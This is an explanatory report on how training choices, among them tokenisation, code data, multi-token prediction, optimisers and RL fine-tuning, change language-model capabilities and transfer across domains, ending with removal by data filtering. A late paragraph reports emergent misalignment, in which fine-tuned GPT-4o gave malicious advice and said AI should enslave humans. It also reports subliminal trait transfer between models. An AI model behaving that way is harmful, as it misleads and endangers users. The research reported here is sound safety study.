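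Path-X was also already on the list of tests, and every Transformer was listed as failing it. The list didn't show that those failures depended partly on how much computation the test required. The same could be true of other low scores.

Longer inputs didn't always improve accuracy, either. On a set of European human rights cases, accuracy rose from 72.2 to 80.7 as the input limit grew from 512 tokens to 8,192, then slipped to 79.2 at 16,384. On hospital records, it dipped from 52.8 to 50.7 at 1,024 tokens before rising to 57.1 at the longest setting. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, points out that the amount of arithmetic in FlashAttention still grows with the square of the input length, and that inputs of around 100,000 tokens or more can require engineers to spread the work across several devices.

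### Splitting numbers into tokens

A tokeniser cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. Most tokenisers build their vocabulary by repeatedly merging common sequences of characters. This compresses text well but splits numbers inconsistently, so 710 might have its own token when 711 doesn't. The tokeniser for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 instead has a token for every number of up to three digits, and it cuts longer numbers into groups of three starting from the left.

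This creates a problem for addition. The tokeniser cuts 8302080 into 830, 208 and 0, and 3529456 into 352, 945 and 6. Their sum, 11831536, becomes 118, 315 and 36. The first token of the sum ends at the hundred-thousands digit, but the first tokens of the inputs end at the ten-thousands digit, so the columns don't line up. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, avoided this by writing the numbers with commas, which forces the tokeniser to group the digits from the right. GPT-3.5's accuracy on sums with seven to nine digits rose from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

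Other separators, such as the hash sign, worked about as well as commas, which suggests the models weren't just responding to a familiar number format. Commas also add tokens, which gives the model more computation before it answers, but extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help. When the sum had more digits than either input, GPT-3.5 was right only 8.25% of the time. Apart from a few malformed answers, its wrong answers always had the first three digits right and the fourth wrong.

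This is a clear case of elicitation. Singh and Strouse didn't retrain anything, so training compute was identical. The models already had most of the skill, since GPT-3.5 did nearly as well when examples in the prompt led it to rewrite the numbers with commas. In Harding and Sharadin's terms, the grouping of digits is a background condition, and an examiner who tested only the default grouping would have underestimated the model. Singh and Strouse had expected left-to-right grouping to cause errors, but not such regular ones.

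Their experiment can't show what happens when a model learns with a different tokeniser from the start. *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) tests this by training very small models to add three-digit numbers. The models differ only in whether they use one token per digit or one token per number. This choice affected both training and performance, mainly through how the output was tokenised. One plausible reason is that a model with single-digit tokens gets a separate training signal for each digit of the answer, while one with whole-number tokens chooses among a thousand options in one step. So a tokeniser can change what a model learns, as well as how easily it shows what it has learned.

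Developers have responded in different ways. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) cites Singh and Strouse as the reason its model groups digits from the right. As a side effect, the first version of the code took minutes to process some documents with very long strings of digits. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), the Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have tokens for every number of up to three digits. The choice may no longer matter much for easy sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports 100% accuracy on simple addition for Llama 3, which has multi-digit tokens, and 98.5% for Gemma 2, which has single-digit ones. Those results don't show that the problem has gone away for longer numbers.

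### Program code in the training mix

Developers include code in training data mainly so that models can write it. Many have long believed that training on code also improves reasoning in ordinary language, and some have included it in the training data of models that weren't meant for programming. Code made up 4.5% of the training data for Llama 2 and 17% for Llama 3.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, tested the belief by pretraining 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In one experiment, they trained six small models from scratch on 200 billion tokens each, varying only the share of code. The model with 25% code did 3.4% better on tests of reasoning in natural language than the model with no code. Reasoning scores held up until code made up about three-quarters of the data, and the model trained only on code did 18.3% worse than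 the one with no code. Both percentages are relative, so a 3.4% gain would raise a score of 50.0 to 51.7.

But world knowledge, measured with trivia-style questions, fell by 3.4% with 25% code, by 31% with 75% and by 86% with code alone. One obvious explanation is that code displaced text. A model with 25% code was trained on 50 billion fewer tokens of ordinary writing, and programs contain few facts about history or geography.

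The order of training matters too. One model was trained on 200 billion tokens of code, then on 200 billion tokens of text with a little code mixed in. It scored 8.8% higher on reasoning than a model trained on 400 billion tokens of text alone, even though it was trained on about half as much text. Another model, trained first on equal parts code and text and then on mostly text, scored 8.2% higher than the text-only model on reasoning and 4.1% higher on world knowledge.

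Freed compute can't explain the code-first result, because the two models were the same size and used the same number of tokens. The most natural explanation is shared computation, meaning that something a network learns from predicting programs remains useful for predicting sentences. The experiment doesn't rule out elicitation, since a little fine-tuning might have brought the text-only model up to the same level. Aryabumi and colleagues were also testing a common belief rather than finding an effect by accident. A developer who adds code to build a programming assistant may not be aiming for better reasoning, but by 2024 that gain was no longer unexpected.

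Earlier results had suggested that the benefits were selective. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), models trained on data with up to 50% Python did about as well on language tasks as models trained without it, and much better on bAbI, a test of keeping track of a changing situation. The gain was less clear when the rest of the data came from a web collection that probably contained some code already. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) found that code improved performance on arithmetic and on tasks that require structured output, but harmed it on tests of grammar and world knowledge. The harm appeared even when the amount of ordinary language stayed fixed, so code displacing ordinary language can't fully explain it.

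More recent work has narrowed the estimates. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) pooled results from existing models and put the best share of code for language tasks at 15–25%. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared nine data mixtures with 25%, 35% or 45% code on individual tests. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday physical situations (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77), and higher on SIQA, which tests common sense about people (0.51). These correlations show the direction and consistency of the change but not its size, and the study included no mixture without code.

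These tests all fall under commonsense reasoning. A developer who watched only the category's average could miss that one part was improving while another got worse.

### Predicting several tokens at once

In ordinary pretraining, the model predicts one token ahead. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (2024), Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues trained models to predict several tokens at once, hoping the models would learn more from the same data. The main body of the network, the trunk, summarizes the text so far. Separate output layers, or heads, then use the summary to predict the next token, the one after that and so on, and training minimizes the sum of their losses. To keep the number of parameters the same, Gloeckle and colleagues removed a layer from the trunk for every head they added.

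After training, a developer can discard the extra heads and use the model as usual, or keep them to draft several tokens ahead. The main head then checks the draft, a method that made text generation up to three times as fast.

The effects on quality were mixed. With 13 billion parameters, models that used the method solved 12% more problems than ordinary models on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 17% more on MBPP, another programming benchmark. The smallest models that used it did worse than ordinary ones. At 7 billion parameters, whether the method helped or hurt depended on the benchmark. The table shows the share of problems that two models of that size solved on the first attempt, after training on 200 billion tokens of code.

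| Training objective | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS (introductory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 30.0% | 22.8% | 2.8% |
| Next four tokens | 33.8% | 24.0% | 1.6% |

In models trained on ordinary text, predicting four tokens ahead slightly lowered scores on multiple-choice tests but improved summaries. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model that predicted two tokens ahead was clearly better than the baseline after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion.

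The models compared had equal parameters and data, so freed compute can't explain the coding gains. A change in what the trunk computes is more likely, and Gloeckle and colleagues looked for one in small models trained on children's stories. They replaced the characters' names with made-up two-token names and checked whether a model that saw the first token of a familiar name could supply the second. Very small models learned this much better with two-token prediction, but by about 100 million parameters the ordinary models had caught up. The coding advantage appears only as models get larger, so this skill can't account for much of it.

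The coding gains weren't unintended, since the aim was to build better models. The losses are the more interesting side effect, and later studies have found more of them. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean language model, compared single-token and multi-token prediction under identical conditions on 60 billion tokens. Predicting several tokens raised scores on some question-answering tests, by 4.6 percentage points on one, and lowered them on others. The report concludes that single-token prediction is the better general objective for small models. *Pre-Training Curriculum for Multi-Token Prediction in Language Models* (Aynetdinov and Akbik, 2025) reports better results from small models that started by predicting one token and gradually added more. Models that went from several tokens down to one were even better at single-token prediction, but they lost the faster generation.

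*AdaMTP* (2026) applies the method to three existing models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They generated text 1.4 to 2.4 times as fast, but each did worse on average than with ordinary training. Gloeckle and colleagues trained their models from scratch, so this is not quite a failed replication, but it does suggest that the extra speed is easier to reproduce than the improvement in quality.

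### Training on cellular automata

If code helps because of its structure, then data with structure but no meaning, such as the output of a cellular automaton, might help too. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once according to a fixed rule. In an elementary one, the cells form a row, each cell is on or off, and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be on or off in eight combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Some rules quickly produce a blank or repeating pattern, some produce something close to noise, and a few produce complicated patterns in between.

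Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate copies of GPT-2 to predict the output of different rules. They then froze each network and trained only new input and output layers to solve puzzles about sequences of coloured shapes and to predict chess moves. Networks that had learned complex rules generally did better than those that had learned simple rules and some that had learned chaotic ones.

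Zhang and colleagues conjecture that creating intelligence "may require only exposure to complexity". Their evidence supports a much narrower claim. Nearly all the networks eventually solved the puzzles, so that comparison measured only how quickly they learned. The chess models still had to train on chess games. Total compute may also have differed, because training on each rule ran for up to 10,000 rounds but stopped early if progress stalled. The experiment was designed to test transfer, so finding it was not unexpected.

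Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, applied the idea to real language models. Their automata use a 12 × 12 grid with ten possible states per cell, and a small, random neural network sets the rule for updating the grid. Every training sequence has a different rule, so a model can predict the next grid well only by inferring the rule from the earlier grids. The researchers trained the language models first on 164 million tokens of these sequences and then on ordinary text, mathematics or code.

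On educational web text, a model with 3 billion parameters that trained first on automata reached 6% lower perplexity than one that skipped them. It matched that model's final perplexity after about 61 billion tokens instead of 98 billion, counting its automata training. Measured by tokens, this is an effective-compute multiplier of 1.6 from data that makes up less than 0.2% of the total. Lee and colleagues also tried ordinary text in place of the automata. The automata did better with the same number of tokens and the same compute, and still did better when the text stage was ten times as long. The researchers had hoped for transfer but describe this result as surprising.

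The case for shared computation is stronger here than for code, because the automata contain no facts or words that could carry over, and Lee and colleagues discarded the layers that connect the network to its vocabulary before training it on text. Most of the benefit came through the attention layers. But simpler automata worked best for code, and more complex ones for mathematics and web text.

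Specific skills also improved less uniformly than loss, and no one could have predicted from the fall in loss alone which benchmark scores would rise. In models with 1.6 billion parameters, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, with 32 attempts per problem. There was no statistically significant gain on HumanEval. On BigBench-Lite, a mixed set of reasoning tasks, accuracy with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

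The approach doesn't always work. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) tested a preliminary stage of training on synthetic data with models for several languages, including Czech and Albanian. In models with 154 million parameters, some setups improved performance in one run but reduced it or had no effect in another. The results also changed with the tokeniser. These models are smaller than any Lee and colleagues used, which may explain part of the difference.

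### A change of optimiser

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes to a model's parameters. Adam and its variant AdamW, long the standard choices, scale each parameter's step separately. Muon, a newer optimiser, treats each matrix of parameters as a unit and evens out the update so that a few directions don't dominate it. It is designed to reach a lower loss with the same computation, and several studies report that it does. Developers have used Muon or its variants to pretrain large models, including Kimi and GLM-4.5.

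By the usual measure, then, Muon increases effective compute, and any ability that improves as the loss falls should benefit. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) examines fine-tuning, where a model has to learn something new without forgetting too much of what it already knew. Muon models also do better here when pretraining data is limited, but AdamW models do better when there is enough of it. The paper links the reversal to how well each model tolerates small changes to its parameters.

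Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) found in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* that models pretrained with Adam, as most open models are, performed worse when fine-tuned with Muon than with Adam. Their experiments suggest that the mismatch between optimisers disrupts knowledge from pretraining, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. The performance gap shrank when they used LoRA, which restricts fine-tuning to a small set of added parameters.

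The earlier comparisons of Muon and AdamW held compute equal but measured only pretraining loss, so they couldn't have detected the effect on fine-tuning. Of the four meanings of "unintended", this effect best fits "not noticed until later". It also makes effective compute harder to define, because a change can lower pretraining loss while making the fine-tuned model worse, and nearly all commercial models are fine-tuned. A regulator adjusting a compute threshold for Muon would get a multiplier above 1 if it used pretraining loss, but could get one below 1 if it used the fine-tuned model's performance and the model had been pretrained on enough data.

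## Fine-tuning experiments: does training on one domain improve others?

A fine-tuning experiment takes a finished model and trains it further in one subject. This is much closer to what a laboratory does to improve its model's programming than a pretraining experiment is, because pretraining changes how a model learns everything. In most fine-tuning experiments, the training also affects other subjects, so a laboratory can't find out everything it did by testing programming alone. Researchers disagree about whether the other subjects get better or worse, and about whether a gain is a new ability.

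### The standard experiment

Researchers score a model on several domains, which are broad areas of work such as mathematics, programming or law. They train a copy of it on problems from one domain, then score the copy on every domain to measure transfer.

Most of these experiments use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, often through an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and a program gives each answer a reward r, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage,

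A = (r − mean reward in the group) / (standard deviation of rewards in the group),

and adjusts the model to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 answers out of 16 are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

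Researchers use "out of domain" both for tests that closely resemble the training task and for tests that differ greatly from it. Dai, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *R1-RE*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to name the relation between two marked phrases in a sentence. After reinforcement learning on a public dataset, its accuracy on a private dataset about mental illness rose from 35.2% to 65.8%. Training by imitation raised it only to 49.8%. The sentences and the list of relations were new, but the task was the same, so the result is weak evidence on whether training on programming would help with law.

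*Paying Less Generalization Tax* (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of a held-out domain, which must have substantially different tools, states or goals from the training domain. A model trained to shop on Amazon is therefore still in its training domain when it shops on eBay, but mathematics would be a held-out domain.

Even then, the domains are "held out" only from fine-tuning, and the model has probably seen all of them in pretraining. Different domains can also share something trivial, such as where the checking program looks for the answer. A model that learns to put its answer there will score higher on all of them. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, tried to limit this problem by using the same instructions in every run and training until accuracy levelled off, so that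 each model had time to learn the format. A stronger control would be a model trained on the format alone.

### Broad gains

For *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) built more than 100 programs that generate puzzles and check the answers. They trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on one category of puzzle at a time. Training on games raised the model's algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6%, a gain of 21.8 percentage points, and its score on puzzles about patterns and sequences from 11.6% to 24.7%. Training on algorithmic tasks, such as sorting and searching, had a larger effect, raising algebra to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%.

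The model barely learned the games themselves. Its reward levelled off early, and in a related experiment, training on some games raised accuracy on a game left out of the training from zero to 3.3%, or about five correct answers across three runs of 50 problems. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that a model learns from games to work within constraints, and that this skill carries over to algebra. But the model can't have picked up much skill from games it barely learned. It may instead have learned something useful for any puzzle, such as working through the steps before answering or giving the answer in the right form. Training on games also lowered the score on ARC puzzles, which involve finding the rule behind a set of coloured grids, from 6.5% to 4.3%.

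*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports transfer in a larger model, with 35 billion parameters. The Qwen team at Alibaba trained it to predict how a computer environment would respond to an action, such as what a terminal would print after a command. Another AI model compared each prediction with the real output and scored it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on terminals alone, the terminal score rose from 32.8 to 47.0. Scores for three other environments also rose, by 11.5 points for software engineering, 11.8 for web search and 5.0 for tools that the model calls through a standard interface.

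These scores measure how well the model predicts, so the higher software score doesn't mean that the model fixed more bugs. The Qwen team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments behave, such as how errors spread. This may be right, but the gains appeared within the first ten steps, which isn't long to learn much about environments. A model could quickly learn what sort of prediction the judge prefers.

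A separate experiment is more persuasive because it tested whether the model could complete tasks. The team trained the same starting model to predict single responses, with no practice at using tools or carrying out multi-step tasks. The model's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of jobs in a terminal, rose from 33.3% to 39.6%. Its score also rose from 62.3 to 71.3 on BFCL v4, which tests choosing and calling software functions, and from 53.6 to 64.9 on Claw-Eval, which tests everyday digital work.

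The model's written reasoning gives some idea of why. Before acting, the model often predicted what would happen, and the share of these predictions that came true on Terminal-Bench rose from 69.9% to 78.3%. One task was to make a mail server accept messages for a mailing list. The old model expected a routing rule to be enough and ran out of time. The new model predicted that the server would reject the unknown address before checking the rule, changed a different setting and passed.

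The team says function calling was entirely absent from this training, but one of the seven kinds of environment its predictive models cover consists of structured tool calls, which look quite similar. The experiment also compares the model only with the version from before this training, so any extra reinforcement learning might have produced some of the gain. Still, the training changed what the model could do in areas where it had not practised acting. It was also short compared with pretraining, so the EU's one-third threshold for modified models would very probably miss a change like this.

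### Where the gains stop

Cheng and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, each on 3,000 problems from one of six domains. Scores in mathematics, programming and science improved after training on almost any of the domains. Scores on logic puzzles, simulation (predicting a program's output without running it) and questions about tables barely improved unless the model trained on them directly. The pattern was very similar at both model sizes.

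Their explanation is that Qwen's pretraining included a lot of mathematics, code and science, so practice in any domain could bring out abilities it already had. Logic puzzles were rarer, and the model had to learn them. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiment didn't vary the pretraining data.

Difficulty also mattered within a single subject. Training on other domains readily improved scores on easier mathematics and programming tests, but helped much less on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, and LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on difficult mathematics scored higher on AIME than one trained on an unfiltered mixture (21.7% against 15.8%), but lower on HumanEval, a basic programming test (73.1% against 82.3%). A developer who removed easy mathematics problems to improve a model's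 mathematics could therefore make it worse at programming, and would find out only by testing programming.

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Barriers*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested 18 publicly available models, and the versions they were trained from, on 16 benchmarks. On average, reinforcement learning raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model had trained on and lowered it by 3.2 points in other domains. Training on mathematics tended to improve programming and vice versa, but neither helped with what the researchers call unstructured reasoning, such as questions about law, finance and medicine.

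Individual models differed widely from these averages. One programming model with 7 billion parameters gained 30 points in its own domain and lost 23 outside it, while the 14-billion-parameter version gained 25 points in its own domain and 24 outside. Some scores also seem to reflect failures to read the model's answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test whose answers are all yes, no or maybe, so random guessing should score about 33%. The model's fall to 1.3% after training on finance is therefore very weak evidence that it lost medical knowledge.

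In a controlled experiment, Hu and colleagues also trained copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from either mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive subjects. The mathematics copy gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost 1.8 points on everything else taken together, though it improved at programming. The copy trained on knowledge-intensive subjects got better at mathematics but worse at those subjects.

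When Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics training with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model from Meta, scores rose by 6.5 points in mathematics and by 1.4 points elsewhere. They emphasise that the gap between the two gains was about 5 points for both models, which is a fair summary of how strongly training favours its own domain. But developers can't tell from the gap whether other abilities will rise or fall, which depended on the starting model in these experiments.

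Transfer looks worst for agents, models that act in an environment over many steps. Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one of four text environments: household tasks (ALFWorld), online shopping (WebShop), a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and laboratory experiments (SciWorld). The base model could hardly do the laboratory tasks, so for the main comparison they first gave it examples of expert behaviour on those tasks, along with its own attempts at the shopping and household tasks. The table shows success rates before and after 150 steps of reinforcement learning.

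| Trained on | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 82.5% | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | 67.0% | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | 49.8% | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | 38.2% |

Every score outside the training environment fell, and similarity between tasks poorly predicted by how much. ALFWorld (household tasks) and SciWorld (laboratory tasks) both involve moving and using objects, yet training on ALFWorld lowered SciWorld scores more than training on the box puzzle did.

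Liu and colleagues noticed that training in environments with long descriptions and long tasks did less damage to other abilities. With only four environments, this could easily be a coincidence, so they tested part of this pattern by adding irrelevant sentences to the descriptions, such as a remark about the colour of a wall. Models trained on the padded text usually kept more of their other abilities. For example, after shopping practice with padded text, the household score was 25.8%, slightly above where it started. The training goal hadn't changed, so the side effects of practice depend on details of the environment that a developer might never think about.

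### Forgetting

The training method has a large effect on how much a model forgets, meaning how much worse it gets at things it could already do. Huan, Li and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems (*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, 2025). One copy imitated correct solutions written by a larger model. The other wrote its own solutions, and reinforcement learning rewarded it when the final answer was right.

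| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
| Science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Both copies learned the mathematics, and both got better at science and planning. The copy trained by imitation lost much of its ability to follow instructions and some of its programming ability, while the other copy improved at both. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference among more than 20 released models. Those trained by reinforcement learning tended to keep or improve their other abilities, while those trained by imitation often did worse on tasks that need little reasoning.

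The likely reason is that imitation changes the model more than reinforcement learning does. Imitation pushes the model towards another model's text at every token, including choices of style and layout that have nothing to do with mathematics. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own answers and changes how likely each one is. Huan and colleagues measured how far each copy's predictions had drifted from the starting model's, and the copy trained by imitation had drifted much further. In the copy trained by reinforcement learning, the words whose ranking changed most were often logical connectives such as "but" and "so".

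Some of the numbers in the table are too extreme to be changes in knowledge. Planning scores rose sixfold after training on mathematics problems, probably because the starting model failed to answer many planning questions in a usable form. The imitator's score of 2.3 on HaluEval is far below what guessing would produce, since the test usually asks for a yes or a no. The model may still be able to spot a false statement but have stopped answering in a way the checker accepts.

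Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve a model's other abilities. When Liu and colleagues used it to train a model for shopping, the model's score on household tasks fell by 58% in relative terms. The score fell by only 22% in a version that had first imitated a mixture of examples, including its own good and bad attempts at household tasks. But the mixture contained no box puzzles, and this version lost 36% of its puzzle score during the same shopping training, while the version without the earlier imitation lost none of its score. Developers can therefore protect an ability by including it in the mixture, but only if they think to include it.

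### New abilities or old ones?

Gains on a held-out domain might be new skill, or they might be old skill that the model now uses more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate these by giving models many attempts. Their measure, pass@k, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. For a model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

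pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and a model solves each one 1% of the time. With one attempt per problem it scores 1%, and with 256 attempts it scores about 92%. If training raises its success rate on one problem to 90% and drops the other to zero, it scores 45% with one attempt, which looks like a huge improvement. But with 256 attempts it scores only 50%, because it never solves the second problem.

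Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. On mathematics, programming and questions about images, models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their starting models when given one attempt, but the starting models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters was about 9% ahead after 128 attempts. The starting models also already gave a reasonable probability to the trained models' solutions. The researchers conclude that this training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach, and sometimes reduces the number it can reach. Models trained to imitate a stronger teacher did solve problems that their starting versions couldn't.

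With enough attempts, a model might guess the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning for the hardest problems. For 24 of the 25 rarely solved school mathematics problems that the starting model got right, at least one of its solutions was valid. The result was the same in programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely.

Other findings support this. Cheng and colleagues describe experiments in which models got much better at mathematics after training with random rewards, or with rewards for answers known to be wrong. These "spurious rewards" carry no information about mathematics, so the models can hardly have learned any from them. Another group got large gains from training on a single problem. But these effects were strong mainly in Qwen models and much weaker in other families, so they are poor evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

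The main reply is that the crossover doesn't always happen. In Cheng and colleagues' own tests on AIME, the 7-billion-parameter starting model caught up with the trained model at 64 attempts, but at 32 billion parameters the trained model stayed ahead throughout. On zebra puzzles, which ask the solver to work out who lives where from a list of clues, the trained models at both sizes solved problems that the starting models didn't. Such puzzles were probably rare in pretraining. Cheng and colleagues also cite work by another group in which much longer training led to strategies that the starting model didn't produce even with extensive sampling.

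The measure also has a weakness. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied, so its 200th attempt may be almost the same as its first. Raising the randomness of the output improved the trained model's results when it had many attempts. Some of the apparent loss of ability may therefore be a loss of variety, which a user can partly reverse by changing one setting.

The algorithm gives some support to each side. If every answer in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing, so training can only strengthen what the model sometimes gets right. But success on easy problems can bring harder ones within reach. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backwards, starting with three letters and adding more whenever accuracy passed 70%. It ended up better, even on the longest words, than a model that had practised on all lengths from the start. Researchers were still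 debating the larger question in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) came out, its title a positive answer to Yue and colleagues' question.

Part of the dispute is about the word "ability". Harding and Sharadin's definition requires reliable success, and a model that is right once in 256 attempts isn't reliable, at least under those conditions. A user who can't check the answers can't benefit from the correct one. But a modest amount of training made many of these successes reliable, which Harding and Sharadin would take as indirect evidence that the model already had the ability.

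For anyone making a task list, it is more useful to know whether testing the starting model can give warning of later gains. If Yue and colleagues are right, an evaluator could sample the model's answers to each problem several hundred times before training and get a rough upper limit on what reinforcement learning will produce. The zebra puzzles suggest that this limit doesn't hold for unfamiliar tasks, where a warning would be most valuable. Sampling is also practical only for tasks that a program can check and that someone has thought to include.

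### Narrow training and broad changes in behaviour

Some of the best-known side effects of fine-tuning are changes in what a model tends to do, rather than what it can do. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then sometimes gave malicious advice or said that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. The same year, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through unrelated data. A model that favoured owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to favour owls more, provided that both came from the same base model. GPT-4o could already write malicious advice, and the training made it more willing to. The experiments show that a small amount of narrow data can change a model's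 behaviour well outside the subject of that data, as we would expect if different behaviours share parameters. That makes a broad change in skill more plausible, but it isn't direct evidence of one, because making a model more willing to do something is much easier than teaching it how.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict between these results goes away if most of the transfer is elicitation, meaning that training in one domain brings out unused ability the model already has in another. The gain would then depend on how much unused ability the model has in the second domain. This fits the easy gains in mathematics and basic programming, the small gains on logic puzzles and the hardest competition problems, and the Reasoning Gym results, where training on games improved algebra but not ARC.

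It also explains why the starting model matters so much. Huan and colleagues started with a model that had only been pretrained, and mathematics practice improved its performance on nearly everything they tested. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Hu and colleagues' main experiment had already learned to reason by imitating a much stronger model, so practice probably had less ability left to bring out. Its programming improved, but its overall score outside mathematics fell.

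Differences between model families are harder to interpret. Stojanovski and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct similar training on generated mathematics problems. The Qwen model improved by 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark and the Llama model by 1.1, although the Llama model was trained for longer. Many reports of broad gains come from Qwen models. If Qwen's pretraining was unusually rich in mathematics, those gains may not carry over to other models. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model transferred better than the Qwen-based one, so model family can't fully explain the differences in transfer.

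The evidence on model size is weaker still. Hu and colleagues report that larger models gain more in the training domain relative to other domains, but Cheng and colleagues saw almost the same pattern at 7 billion parameters as at 32 billion. Neither group tested models close in size to the largest commercial ones.

The length of training may explain more. The gains in *Qwen-AgentWorld* came within ten steps, and Hu and colleagues found that the gap between the training domain and the others widened as training went on, then levelled off. When Liu and colleagues doubled the amount of practice on the box puzzle, performance on other tasks fell slightly further. A reasonable guess is that early training teaches habits that help with almost every task, such as answering in the right form and checking each step, and that later training increasingly favours the practised task. A laboratory that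 tests its model only at the end of training would see only the net effect, and could miss an ability that improved early and then declined.

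## Removal experiments: can one capability be taken out alone?

Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model forget an ability by accident. Removal experiments try to cause such a loss on purpose and limit it to one ability. If researchers can prevent or delete a capability without changing anything else the model can do, the capability is separable to that extent. In practice, researchers check only the other abilities they choose to test, so they can miss damage to the rest.

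Researchers can leave text about a subject out of the training data, confine what a model learns from that text to parameters they can delete later, or try to erase the knowledge from a finished model. The first two methods work fairly well for knowledge, such as facts about pathogens. There is much less evidence about skills such as programming, but it suggests that skills are harder to remove without affecting other capabilities.

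### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that lacked specialised knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, filtering the training data with key terms that a language model had listed from about 24,000 documents on the subject. The stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage. In a weaker version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final stage and removed 4.96% of that stage's documents.

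O'Brien and colleagues measured the target knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about relevant but fairly harmless facts. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on the original test, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models scored lower than the unfiltered one on the reduced test and no better than chance on the harder version.

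The researchers saw no overall loss in scores on 53 non-biology subjects from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, or on tests of common sense and reading comprehension. This is good evidence that a model can lack one body of facts and still be normal in most other ways. But these were fairly weak models, which the researchers trained only until the unfiltered one reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio. They also acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard benchmarks miss.

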